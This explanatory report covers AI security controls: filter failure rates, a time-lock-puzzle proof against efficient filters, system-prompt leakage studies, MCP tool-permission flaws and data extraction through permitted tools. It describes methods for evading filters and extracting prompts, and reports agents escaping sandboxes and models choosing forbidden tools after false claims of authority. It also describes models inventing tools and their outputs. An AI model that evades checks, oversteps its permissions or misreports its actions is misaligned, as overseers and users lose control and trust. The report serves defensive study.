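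For the shop, the mail server's list of addresses is clearly better. But no such list exists for the biology model, because the harm depends on what the answer means. Siddiqui and colleagues want to prohibit detailed guidance for making human pathogens more lethal, whatever the context. A developer can write that rule in one sentence, but a program still has to estimate whether a given answer breaks it.

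The best screens are good at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one built for Anthropic's Claude models. Its first stage, which needs little computation, uses the model's internal activity to score every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system refused 0.05% of real users' requests. That figure includes correct refusals, so the share of legitimate requests blocked is lower. A provider can also exempt scientists whose identity it has verified. The system added 3.5% to the computation required, and testers found serious weaknesses at a rate about 43% lower than for a simpler screen that added 150%. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

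### What a small miss rate means over many attempts

Suppose a screen misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and attackers make 10,000 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. On average, 10 attempts get through. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045, so the attackers have a 99.995% chance of at least one success. That chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts.

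Real attempts are not independent. A screen with fixed weights and a fixed threshold normally gives the same text the same score, so someone who sends one wording 10,000 times will either always fail or always succeed. If 1 in 1,000 wordings gets through, the average number of successes is still 10, but the chance of at least one success is 0.1%, compared with 99.995% if the attempts were independent. For slight variations on one wording, the chance is somewhere in between.

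Attackers who learn from their failures do much better. If studying the refusals raises their chance of success per attempt from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, they have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. The measured miss rate may not apply to them, because they design requests to fool this specific screen. Dongol cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

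The number of answers the attacker needs also matters. If a harmful project requires eight answers, and each takes a separate successful attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the attacker needs 8,000 attempts on average. An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, which is why testers look for one. If the provider closes an account after 20 blocked requests, someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt has about a 2% chance of success before losing the account. However, a group with 500 accounts can still make 10,000 attempts.

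This arithmetic doesn't apply to the mail server's address list, because the 10,000th request to send a message to a forbidden address fails just like the first. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly distinguish mechanisms that can be beaten by trying every possibility from those that can't. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which may be enough against someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer that tries a million per second can try them all in less than half a second. To beat the second kind of mechanism, an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or find an error in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

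### Can a better filter catch everything?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter can pick out all the harmful prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message quickly so that opening it takes a long, fixed amount of computation. The sender chooses two prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a starting number r. The key to the message is

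r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, square the result, and so on t times. As far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The sender knows p and q and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent to e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1). With toy values of p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give a key of 16. The shortcut reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 24, and 2^24 mod 55 is also 16. In a real puzzle, t is enormous and n is too large for anyone to find p and q.

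An attacker encrypts a harmful request with such a key, which produces a random-looking string of digits. A filter might notice that string, so the attacker hides it in ordinary prose. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words, and the attacker uses the encrypted digits to determine those choices. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that doesn't have time for t squarings can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

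The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, since a filter that costs as much as the model is unattractive, and Ball and colleagues ask who would then make sure that the filter itself was safe.
- The filter can't see inside the model while it is in use. The first stage of the Claude screen does see inside, so the theorem doesn't cover it.
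- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in.
- The model knows how to decode such prompts. Ball and colleagues construct one that does, and they call its behaviour contrived.

The last assumption matters most in practice. The theorem doesn't show that any existing model would decode a request hidden in this way, and a model trained for ordinary purposes has no obvious reason to. Ball and colleagues answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody used them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. Their warning applies most strongly to anyone who runs a model from a source they don't trust. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key, related theorems show that even filters with more computing power than the model will fail.

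In the first construction, the model answers the hidden request openly, so a second filter on its outputs could catch the answer unless the request included an instruction to reply in code. Ball and colleagues therefore also prove that any model has an altered version whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, but which are harmful by a standard that takes a very long computation to apply. This result is relevant only where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. They agree that filtering outputs is easy where harm is easy to recognise.

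Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no efficient filter works for every possible model, so a guarantee would need to rest on facts about the particular model. That claim is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The result doesn't apply to the payment server, which doesn't need to detect a hidden request because the refund arrives as an account number and an amount, whatever the prompt concealed.

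### What a binding barrier leaves open

A barrier can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong rule. If the shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $500 but doesn't limit their number, forty refunds of $490 would cost it $19,600 without breaking the rule. Such mistakes are hard to rule out because, as Saltzer and Schroeder note, the aim is to prevent every unauthorised use, and proving success would mean anticipating every threat. They also warn that people who focus on a mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat may become overconfident about the system around it.

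A rule can be right while its settings are wrong, as when an engineer opens a network connection for a test and forgets to close it, or gives the agent a login with more rights than intended. Besides checking who has access today, Saltzer and Schroeder would ask who can change the permissions, and who can change that person's right to do so. In 2026, AI agents left the test environments meant to contain them on several occasions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* covers another.

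An action that the rules allow can also do harm, and human approval may not prevent it if the approval doesn't specify the action's contents. In one of Dongol's examples, a user reads an agent's draft reply and approves sending it, but the approval permits any one email. Before the agent sends the reply, it obeys a planted instruction and uses the approval to email private data to the attacker. The monitor then blocks the real reply because the approval has already been used. Tying the approval to the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the reply.

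Anderson's design assumed some protections, including reliable identification of users, secure communications and a locked computer room. It also needed trustworthy builders, because a programmer could leave a secret way past the monitor. These assumptions are reasonable when a company runs a model on its own servers, but they fail when someone downloads the weights, because that person controls the computer the model runs on. The screen on the biology model then no longer has to run on every attempt, and the person it was meant to restrain can change it. Publishing the classifier alongside the weights doesn't help, because whoever downloads them can leave it off.

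## Hidden system prompts

Many developers protect their system prompt only by keeping it off the screen and perhaps telling the model not to repeat it. Researchers have tested this kind of secrecy on thousands of applications and hundreds of models.

### What developers put in the prompt

Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt behind its Claude apps, which gives a fair idea of what a large developer writes. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions from February and April 2026. The newer one tells Claude not to give precise diet or exercise figures to a user who shows signs of disordered eating, and lets it decline to give one-word answers on contested issues. Anthropic also dropped a line telling Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely", presumably because the new model overused them less. The prompt can also inform Claude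 of events after its training data ended, such as Anthropic suspending access to two models in June 2026, which was the subject of a notice quoted by Willison (2026).

The prompt may be most of a small developer's product. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed the prompts they extracted from about a thousand commercial applications. Every prompt contained the task and operating rules in enough detail for a rival to rebuild the application. About 5% described internal workflows, such as which tools the application calls and with what inputs, and nearly as many contained private documents. Developers had left personal details in 2.9% of the prompts, including some home addresses. About 17 applications (1.6%) exposed access secrets such as API keys, the passwords one program uses to access another.

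Developers hide system prompts to keep competitors from copying their work and attackers from studying the rules to find exceptions. Any credentials in the prompt are mostly there because the model needs them to call a tool and the prompt is an easy place to put them.

### Why the secret is hard to keep

A model has to read its system prompt to follow it, so the developer can't withhold the prompt from the model without losing the effect of the instructions. The model then talks to the same people the developer is hiding the prompt from. Labels mark which text came from the developer and which from the user, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) stresses that these labels are only a convention.

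Yang and colleagues looked inside three small open-weight models to see why an instruction to keep the prompt secret so often loses. When a model writes a word, it gives each piece of the earlier text a score for relevance and turns the scores into weights, which determine how much each piece influences the result. The weight of piece i is

a_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)),

where s_i is its score and n is the number of pieces. Because the scores are exponents, a lead of 1 point gives a piece about 2.7 times the weight of its rival, and a lead of 3 points gives it about 20 times. In successful attacks, the words of the attacker's request scored only slightly higher than the words of the protective instruction, but the conversion into weights widened the gap a great deal. The instruction had often lost most of its influence by the first word of the reply. Yang and colleagues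 attribute the small initial lead to the request being closer in meaning to the answer the model is about to write, which is true of almost any request.

A model that never quotes its prompt still reveals it by acting on it. A customer who asks a shop's assistant about returning something after 29, 30 and 31 days will soon find the deadline. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a non-profit's widely used list of security risks, describes it as almost certain that attackers can work out many of the rules from ordinary use, without seeing the exact wording. A hidden prompt therefore fails the first condition for a guarantee, because the text is present in the system and the people it is hidden from can talk to that system.

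### How often prompts leak

Published studies all report high leak rates, but they measure different things. The best-known figure comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025). Custom GPTs are assistants that people build on OpenAI's models by writing instructions and attaching files, and then publish in its store. The researchers sent each one the same single request for its instructions and recorded whether the reply revealed them. The abstract reports 14,904 custom GPTs and a leak rate of 92.2%. The body of the paper reports 92.9%, and its counts by category add up to 4,318 leaks among roughly 4,650 GPTs, so the leak test seems to have covered about a third of the collection. That is still a very large sample, and the attack was weak because it used only one request and didn't adapt it to each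 GPT.

However, the GPTs were old. All of them had appeared by March 2024, and those that answered when the researchers asked about their underlying model named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Eight of OpenAI's own chat models, including GPT-4, did not leak in response to the same request. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on how a developer customises a GPT than on the underlying model.

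Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications from each of six platforms, run by OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if the same query produced the same content in at least seven of ten tries and two researchers who read the logs agreed it was a leak. Depending on the platform, 81% to 93.5% of the applications leaked. About 52% of these had instructions in the prompt forbidding it.

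*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could extract the system prompts of 41 commercial models in January 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper reports success on all 41 and concludes that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". But for most of these models, the researchers had no original prompt to compare with, so they counted a leak when repeated extractions agreed. A program turned each text into a list of numbers and measured how close the lists were. Identical texts scored 1, and the pass mark was 0.7. Only one model, Grok, gave its prompt word for word. For 68% of the models, the agent recovered no more than a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless.

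That is weak evidence of a leak. The agent reached the models through an interface for programmers, where Anthropic, for example, does not apply its published app prompts. Some of the 41 models may therefore have had little or no hidden prompt, and a model trained to be helpful and harmless will describe itself that way whenever someone asks. The cases with a known original are more convincing. The extracted text scored 0.89 against Grok's published prompt, and 0.94 against part of a prompt that others had recovered by reverse-engineering Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code's main agent had disclosed its own instructions when asked.

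Zoppi Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem by planting the secret themselves. They gave every model the same prompt, containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form, and counted a leak only if the exact code appeared in a reply. An AI agent supervised by a human carried out the attacks. The targets were all 363 text models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The researchers could not test 17 of them. Of the other 346, 296 (86%) revealed the code, including 116 that did so in response to the first request the researchers tried, a single message.

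About half of the 50 models that did not leak their codes were OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1, and most of the others were recent models from Anthropic, Google and other developers. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 leaked, but the later Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and Grok 4.6 and 4.7 did not. Towards the end, the attackers tried several kinds of request, each in hundreds of conversations, and got one more code. Training models to put the developer's instructions first is evidently working better than it used to.

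Zoppi Serpa and colleagues don't call these models secure, since a different attack might succeed. The test also required an exact copy of a string that the model never needs to use. A model can work normally without revealing a code, but it has to act on its return policy. The January conclusion is therefore too strong for a short, unused secret in the newest models, but about right for the general content of a working prompt.

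### What defences achieve

Asking the model not to reveal its system prompt is the easiest defence, and its results vary widely. Zheng and colleagues tested it on four leading models with known prompts. A plain instruction lowered the average similarity between extracted and real text from 0.719 to 0.676, a cut of 6.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with the instruction than without it. A long instruction describing the known types of attack cut similarity by 18.4%. Das, Amini and Wu (2025) found in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that an instruction reduced leaks to zero on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but 65% to 75% of attacks still worked on the smaller Gemma-2. They counted only near-complete copies, with a similarity of at least 0.9, so their figures would miss an attack that extracted a paraphrase of half the prompt. They also used only three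 attacks, none of which adapted to the defence.

Das and colleagues also tried an enforced barrier, a filter that blocks any reply sharing a long enough run of words with the prompt. It held leaks to 2% or less on the two GPT models, though up to 32% of attacks still succeeded in one test on Llama-3. The filter would miss a translation of the prompt, which shares almost no words with the original.

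Stronger defences tend to make the application worse. Some replace the written prompt with a learned list of numbers that has the same effect on the model but can't be read as text. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this brought leakage close to the minimum on a ten-point scale, but ordinary replies scored only about 4 to 5 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 6 to 7.6 when developers just reworded the prompt. Their own method keeps the written prompt and adds a short learned sequence that strengthens the model's attention to the protective instruction. It leaked about as little, with usefulness over 33% higher on average, but only a platform that controls the model can use it.

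The most recent approach is to screen users' messages before they reach the model. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) check both single messages and whole sessions for suspicious patterns, and block what they detect. Against two attack programs that adapt to each reply, exact leaks fell to at most 1% and partial leaks to between 1% and 9%. The screen wrongly blocked up to 3.4% of harmless messages. At the highest rate, a shop that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would have 340 of them blocked. Nayan and colleagues state that the screen does not provide formal confidentiality, and they exclude attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

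### Two prompts under OWASP's rule

OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It recommends keeping anything sensitive where the model can't directly reach it, and having a separate, predictable program decide who may do what.

The first prompt, for the online shop, includes a rule that refunds above $500 need a member of staff, and the payment server rejects any larger refund from the assistant's login. A customer who extracts the prompt learns a limit they could have asked for, and the server still rejects a $501 refund. OWASP gives a similar example of a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and warns that attackers could use the information to exceed it. They could do so only if the model alone applies the limit, and then hiding the number helps little, because a customer who has never seen the rule may still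 get the model to break it.

The second prompt comes from a popular travel-planning application in the study by Yang and colleagues. The developer had included a key for Amap, a mapping service, in the prompt so that the model could request routes. Anyone who extracts the prompt can use Amap on the developer's account without opening the chatbot again, so disclosing the prompt is itself a security breach. Kerckhoffs's remedy, changing the key, fails if the developer puts the new key in the same prompt.

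The developer should move the key to the program that runs the tool. The model outputs a route request, the program adds the key and sends the request to Amap, and only the route comes back to the model. As long as the program doesn't return the key in an error message, the model never receives it, so no wording can get the model to reveal it. Leaving the key out of the prompt therefore protects it better than hiding the prompt does.

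Safety instructions fall between these cases. No server can enforce a rule about disordered eating, and the rule's wording may help someone get around it. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a model provides more detail in an "educational context", so an attacker who knows this will claim to be a teacher. Keeping the rule secret makes the attack somewhat harder. Developers should still test such rules with people who have read them, because attackers may have read them too.

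### What secrecy and publication buy

Hiding a system prompt usually delays its extraction only briefly. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, extracting the prompt took an average of 4.8 messages for models available only through their developers' interfaces, and fewer for less restricted models. Public collections already hold the prompts of more than thirty AI products, including the programming tools Cursor and Replit. A delay may be useful for information that soon stops mattering, such as the name of a product a week before its launch.

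Preventing copying is a better reason to hide a system prompt, at least for a developer whose product is mainly a prompt. Hiding it stops casual imitators, but not a competitor willing to spend an afternoon extracting it. Platforms disagree about how much leaks matter. When Yang and colleagues reported the leaks they had found, Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid rewards, while the other four platforms acknowledged the reports without rating them. A company that sells access to its own model loses less if its prompt leaks, because a rival would still need a comparable model.

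Publishing system prompts lets outsiders check what a company has told its model to do, and lets users tell a deliberate instruction from a quirk of training. Anthropic began publishing its prompts in August 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports that the company's stated aim was to help developers and the public understand how the models work. xAI followed in May 2025, after someone caused a scandal by changing the prompt of its Grok bot on the social network X without authorisation. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the company responded by putting its prompts online and tightening its reviews.

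These benefits depend on the published prompt being the one in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed a line in the prompt for antisemitic replies from Grok, and Willison found that the line had never appeared in the published history. He recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Anthropic's record is also incomplete. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* covers one version of the core prompt for each current model, and that version is used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which the company does not publish. Willison also notes that the published text omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, although Claude listed them when he asked.

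Few other companies publish their system prompts. The latest comparison across developers, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), credits Anthropic and xAI with disclosing prompts and records no disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, so it is unclear whether xAI still does. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model, so a regulator can read it even if the public can't.

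## Hidden tools and permission checks

Unlike a system prompt, a tool can be completely hidden from the model. But this protects the shop's money only if the program that runs the tools also blocks calls to the hidden one.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the standard's July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company that wants agents to use its software runs an MCP server, a program that offers a set of tools. The program that runs the agent is the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, describes the messages that the client and server exchange.

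The client first sends the server a list request. The server returns an entry for each tool with its name, description and required input format. One of the shop's entries might be "create_refund", which takes an order number and an amount. The client puts these entries in the model's context window. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a call request with the tool's name and inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

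The call request doesn't show whether the server listed create_refund for this agent. The July 2026 version of the protocol also abolished sessions, so each request is independent, and a client that already has a tool's name can call it without requesting the list. The specification lets a server give callers different lists depending on their permissions, and separately requires every server to have access controls. Leaving a tool off the list removes it from what the model reads but doesn't stop the server from running it.

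A server is also not allowed to change its tool list because of earlier requests on the same connection. If the shop wants the refund tool to disappear once the agent has read a customer's complaint, either the client has to remove it, or the server has to keep listing it and refuse calls to it.

### Calls to tools that are not on the list

A flaw in an MCP server shows the difference. The server lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system companies use to run programs across many computers. Administrators could choose settings that were meant to restrict agents, for example to tools that only read information. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that these settings removed the forbidden tools from the list, but the server still ran them for any client that called them by name. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and calls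 the control "effectively cosmetic". The developers fixed it in version 3.6.0. An administrator who tested the settings by asking the agent what it could do would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

A model can produce the name of an unlisted tool in several ways. Developers give tools descriptive names, which makes them easier to predict. The tool may have been listed earlier, or its name may appear in public code that the model was trained on. Clients also keep copies of the list to save time. In the specification's example, a copy stays valid for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), so if a shop removed its refund tool at noon, some agents might still see it until 12:05. Somebody can also plant the name in text that the model reads, such as a complaint or a web page.

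If the server doesn't check calls, the tool's name works as a weak password. The specification warns against a similar mistake with handles, the identifiers a server issues for things like shopping baskets. It advises servers to check the caller's rights whenever someone presents a handle. A server that can't tell callers apart should make its handles random and hard to guess. A standard random identifier has about 5 × 10^36 possible values, but a stranger might guess a tool name like "create_refund" on the first try.

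Models sometimes call tools they were not given. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, showed ten models a selection of ten tools from a registry of 100, and sent each model 60 prompts designed to provoke faulty calls. When the models wrote their calls as plain text for another program to interpret, they made 34 calls to tools that did not exist, such as "wipe_disk". When the provider's interface restricted them to the listed tools, they made 3, all from two small open-weight models. Larger models were not reliably better. But the models almost never called real tools outside the permitted set, so a model guessing a hidden tool's name is probably a smaller danger than a person who knows the name and plants it in the model's input.

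Iyer argues that the program running the tools must reject every name it doesn't recognise. Permission rules written for particular tools aren't enough, because no rule covers an invented name, and a program that runs whatever no rule forbids will let it through. Iyer counts such calls as executed, which overstates the danger, since an invented tool normally has no code to run. The risk is greater when the program matches inexact names to real tools, because a request for "delete_files" could then run "delete_file". In one comparison, a program that accepted names within one letter of a real tool's name let through a third of the invented calls.

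Denying by default blocks calls to both invented and hidden tool names. The company gateway in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) uses the same rule to decide which tools a caller sees and to check each call when it arrives, so the list and the check can't differ. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) puts the check in the client, which keeps a fixed list of permitted tools for each server and consults it before every call, whatever tools the server advertises. If the list permits only searching a mailbox, the client blocks a request to delete messages before it reaches the network. This is useful when a company connects its agent to a server that someone else runs.

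### Uppala's experiment

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, published in May, compared forbidding a tool with hiding it. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools based on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each one with a domain, such as payments or analytics. Each agent had permission for one domain only. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks that tempted agents to use a tool from another domain, 50 of each of these kinds:

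- direct requests for the forbidden action
- requests that only implied it
- false claims of authority
- harmless first steps that led up to a forbidden second one

When Uppala hid no tools, the models saw between 71 and 182 at a time. In the first condition, they saw the tools from both domains with no guidance. In the second, a system prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others, however the task was framed. In the third, a proxy (a program between the client and the tools) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

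| Model | No instruction | Prompt forbids the tools | Proxy hides the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models in the first column had not been told to avoid the forbidden tools, although the abstract says the high rates there occurred "even when explicitly instructed not to". That column therefore mainly shows how well the forbidden tools suited the tasks. The second column, where the models did receive the instruction, tests prompting. The instruction helped Llama a great deal and Qwen only a little. On requests that implied the forbidden action, Qwen chose a forbidden tool more often with the instruction (58% of tasks) than without it (52%).

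Uppala also forced the models to choose a tool every time, so they could not decline. A further test let them decline and used 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. When only the prompt restrained the models, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Some of Haiku's 11.5% may therefore come from the forced choice.

The percentages probably don't carry over to the best current models. Qwen and Llama were small open-weight models, and Haiku was the smallest model in Anthropic's range. One author built the proxy, wrote the tasks and tried only one wording of the prompt. Still, the results are good evidence that a prompt that restrains one model may barely affect another, and a developer can't tell which will happen without testing.

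### Where the zero comes from

The zeros in the last column are not measurements in the same sense as the other figures. If a model could see the forbidden tools and chose none of them in 200 tasks, its true rate of choosing them could still be as high as 1.5%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 tasks without a mistake (0.985^200 ≈ 0.049). At that rate, a shop that received 1,000 such requests a day might see 15 forbidden calls a day.

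The proxy's figure of zero has no such margin of error. The models had to choose from a list that contained no forbidden tools, so any number of tasks would have given the same result. Uppala acknowledges that the figure holds "by construction". A developer has to inspect the proxy to decide whether to believe the figure.

The filter on the list guarantees only that the model does not see the forbidden tools. The flawed Kubernetes server also had this filter. A second check enforces Uppala's zero. When a call arrives, the proxy looks up the agent's role and the tool's tag, and rejects the call if they don't match, even if the model invented the tool's name or copied it from a planted instruction. The experiment recorded which tool each model chose, so it did not test this check. But the check is a short, deterministic program and can serve as a reference monitor if every call must pass through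 it.

Uppala did not test the second check alone, with every tool visible. In that setup, the models would have kept choosing forbidden tools about as often as before, and the proxy would have rejected all of those calls. Once a reliable check screens the calls, hiding the tools adds little security and mostly prevents failed attempts.

The guarantee also depends on tools being tagged correctly. If someone tags a refund tool "analytics" by mistake, every analytics agent can use it. Uppala assumes attackers can't steal the key that signs agents' logins or tamper with the registry. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that hands its task to another agent with wider permissions.

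### Four ways to stop a refund

In one of Uppala's tasks, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent refund of $5,000. Haiku chose the refund tool. Suppose the same message reaches the online shop's support agent, which isn't allowed to issue refunds.

If the shop relies on a rule in the prompt, the money is safe only as long as the model follows the rule. With such a rule in the prompt, the models Uppala tested chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 34% of the tasks that involved false claims of authority.

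If the shop hides the refund tool but its server would still run it if called, this message will probably fail, because the model sees no tool that issues refunds. The sender can try again with the tool's name and input format, which are easy to find if the shop uses popular software. Only some clients will refuse to pass on the name of an unlisted tool. The shop is relying on secrecy, much as a developer does when hiding a system prompt.

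If the server checks permissions, knowing the refund tool's name doesn't help the agent, because its login carries no right to issue refunds. However, if staff use the same server, the server still holds a credential (a key or login that proves a right to act) that can move money. Safety then depends on the server correctly distinguishing the agent's requests from those of staff.

Many servers don't do this well. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found missing, cached or reused authorization in 46.4% of them. With cached authorization, a manager might sign in to the refund server in the morning, and the server would store the approval without recording whom it was for. If the support agent requested a refund that afternoon, the server would issue it. The weaknesses vary in severity. Among 87 popular projects,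 the researchers found 8 with flaws that could let attackers run commands on the server. The shop should test its own server with a login that lacks refund rights before relying on the check.

Finally, the shop can keep every refund credential away from the agent. The agent's programs get a key that can look up payments but not return money, and staff issue refunds from a separate system with their own logins. The message then fails even if it persuades the model, names the right tool and reaches a server with a caching fault, because no program the agent can use can send a refund request that the payment company will accept. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes a similar arrangement at GitHub, whose MCP server for automated workflows is read-only. Changes go through a separate job with its own permissions.

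This omission provides a real guarantee because it can meet all four conditions for one. The authority to issue refunds is absent from everything the agent can reach, only the shop's administrators could supply it, and nobody can work out a long random key from other information. The fourth condition, that the refund requires the key, holds only because of an enforced barrier at another company: the payment company rejects requests without a key. That external check is part of the reason missing authority is a stronger safeguard than missing knowledge.

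The guarantee is easy to lose. Suppose a developer gives the agent a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer, so it can search log files. If a colleague has left the staff key in a settings file on that computer, the agent can read the key and contact the payment company without a refund tool. A web browser where a manager is still logged in creates the same problem.

An agent without the refund tool can still cost the shop the same money through other tools. It might be able to issue gift cards or create a discount code for 100% off. It might also email the finance team, who trust messages from the support system and could make the refund themselves. The shop therefore has to check what each tool can do, and check again whenever it connects another server. An accounting server added to handle invoices, for example, may also let the agent issue credit notes.

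### What a shorter list is good for

Hiding tools is still useful when a permission check backs it up. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* warns that an agent with hundreds of tools is more likely to pick the wrong one. It recommends letting the agent search for relevant tools and using a separate check to refuse any call that no policy permits. A shorter list also saves space in the context window. Uppala estimates that naming the permitted tools for a registry of 500 would take about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in every request.

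Hiding a tool also prevents users from learning about it by persuading the agent to list its tools. Tool descriptions can contain planted instructions, which can't influence a model that never reads them. In Jin and colleagues' system, the host program can shorten the list of tools the model sees, but a separate permission engine decides whether each call goes ahead. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) generates the list from the caller's current permissions, so an agent doesn't waste time on tools it can't use.

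Hiding forbidden tools has a mixed effect on ordinary work. Uppala gave the models 140 harmless requests that their permitted tools could satisfy. Compared with showing every tool and giving no instruction, hiding the forbidden ones raised Llama's success rate from 73.6% to 82.1% and Haiku's from 16.4% to 18.6%, but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%. The proxy never blocked a permitted call, so the differences come from how the models chose among the tools they saw. With only 140 requests, some of the differences may be due to chance.

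A model that lacks the right tool may use the wrong one. Even with the forbidden tools hidden, Llama made a tool call for 71% of the requests it had no suitable tool for. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for a related failure, in which a model that needs a missing tool invents both the tool and its output, and links stronger reasoning to more of this behaviour. For example, a model might make up a clock function and then report a time. In the shop, the equivalent would be telling a customer that a refund has gone through. The prompt should therefore say that staff handle refunds, even though the refund tool is hidden, so that the agent can tell the customer something true.

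It can also be hard to know in advance which tools a task needs. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive first, and a list of tools drawn up from the request could easily omit the search tool. Their system, ToolFence, can therefore add missing permissions during a task.

### What permitted tools can reveal

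Permission checks apply to one call at a time, so an attacker may be able to collect a great deal through calls that are all allowed, especially when a tool searches a private collection such as a company's research reports. In that case, the developer withholds the collection itself and shows users only the agent's answers.

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of such a collection someone could rebuild just by asking questions. Its attack program, ToolSiphon, never sees the tool's raw output. It first finds phrases that fit the target tool better than similar tools, so that the agent is more likely to use the target. It then uses names and other specific details from each answer in its next question, which gradually leads it to records it hasn't seen. For example, if an answer about pelvic pain mentions a particular disease, the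 program next asks about cases of that disease.

Each test used 200 records and 200 questions. ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records on average when it had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% without them. The recovered text was often close to the original but not always word for word. On a medical collection, the attack recovered 82% of the records, while 200 ordinary exam-style questions recovered 41% and 1,000 recovered 53%.

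These collections were small, and the attacker could ask one question per record. When Zang and colleagues enlarged the collection to 700 and then 1,000 records without allowing more questions, the attacker recovered a smaller share. A shop's 100,000 documents would be much harder to copy, although an attacker interested in only one subject might not need many of them.

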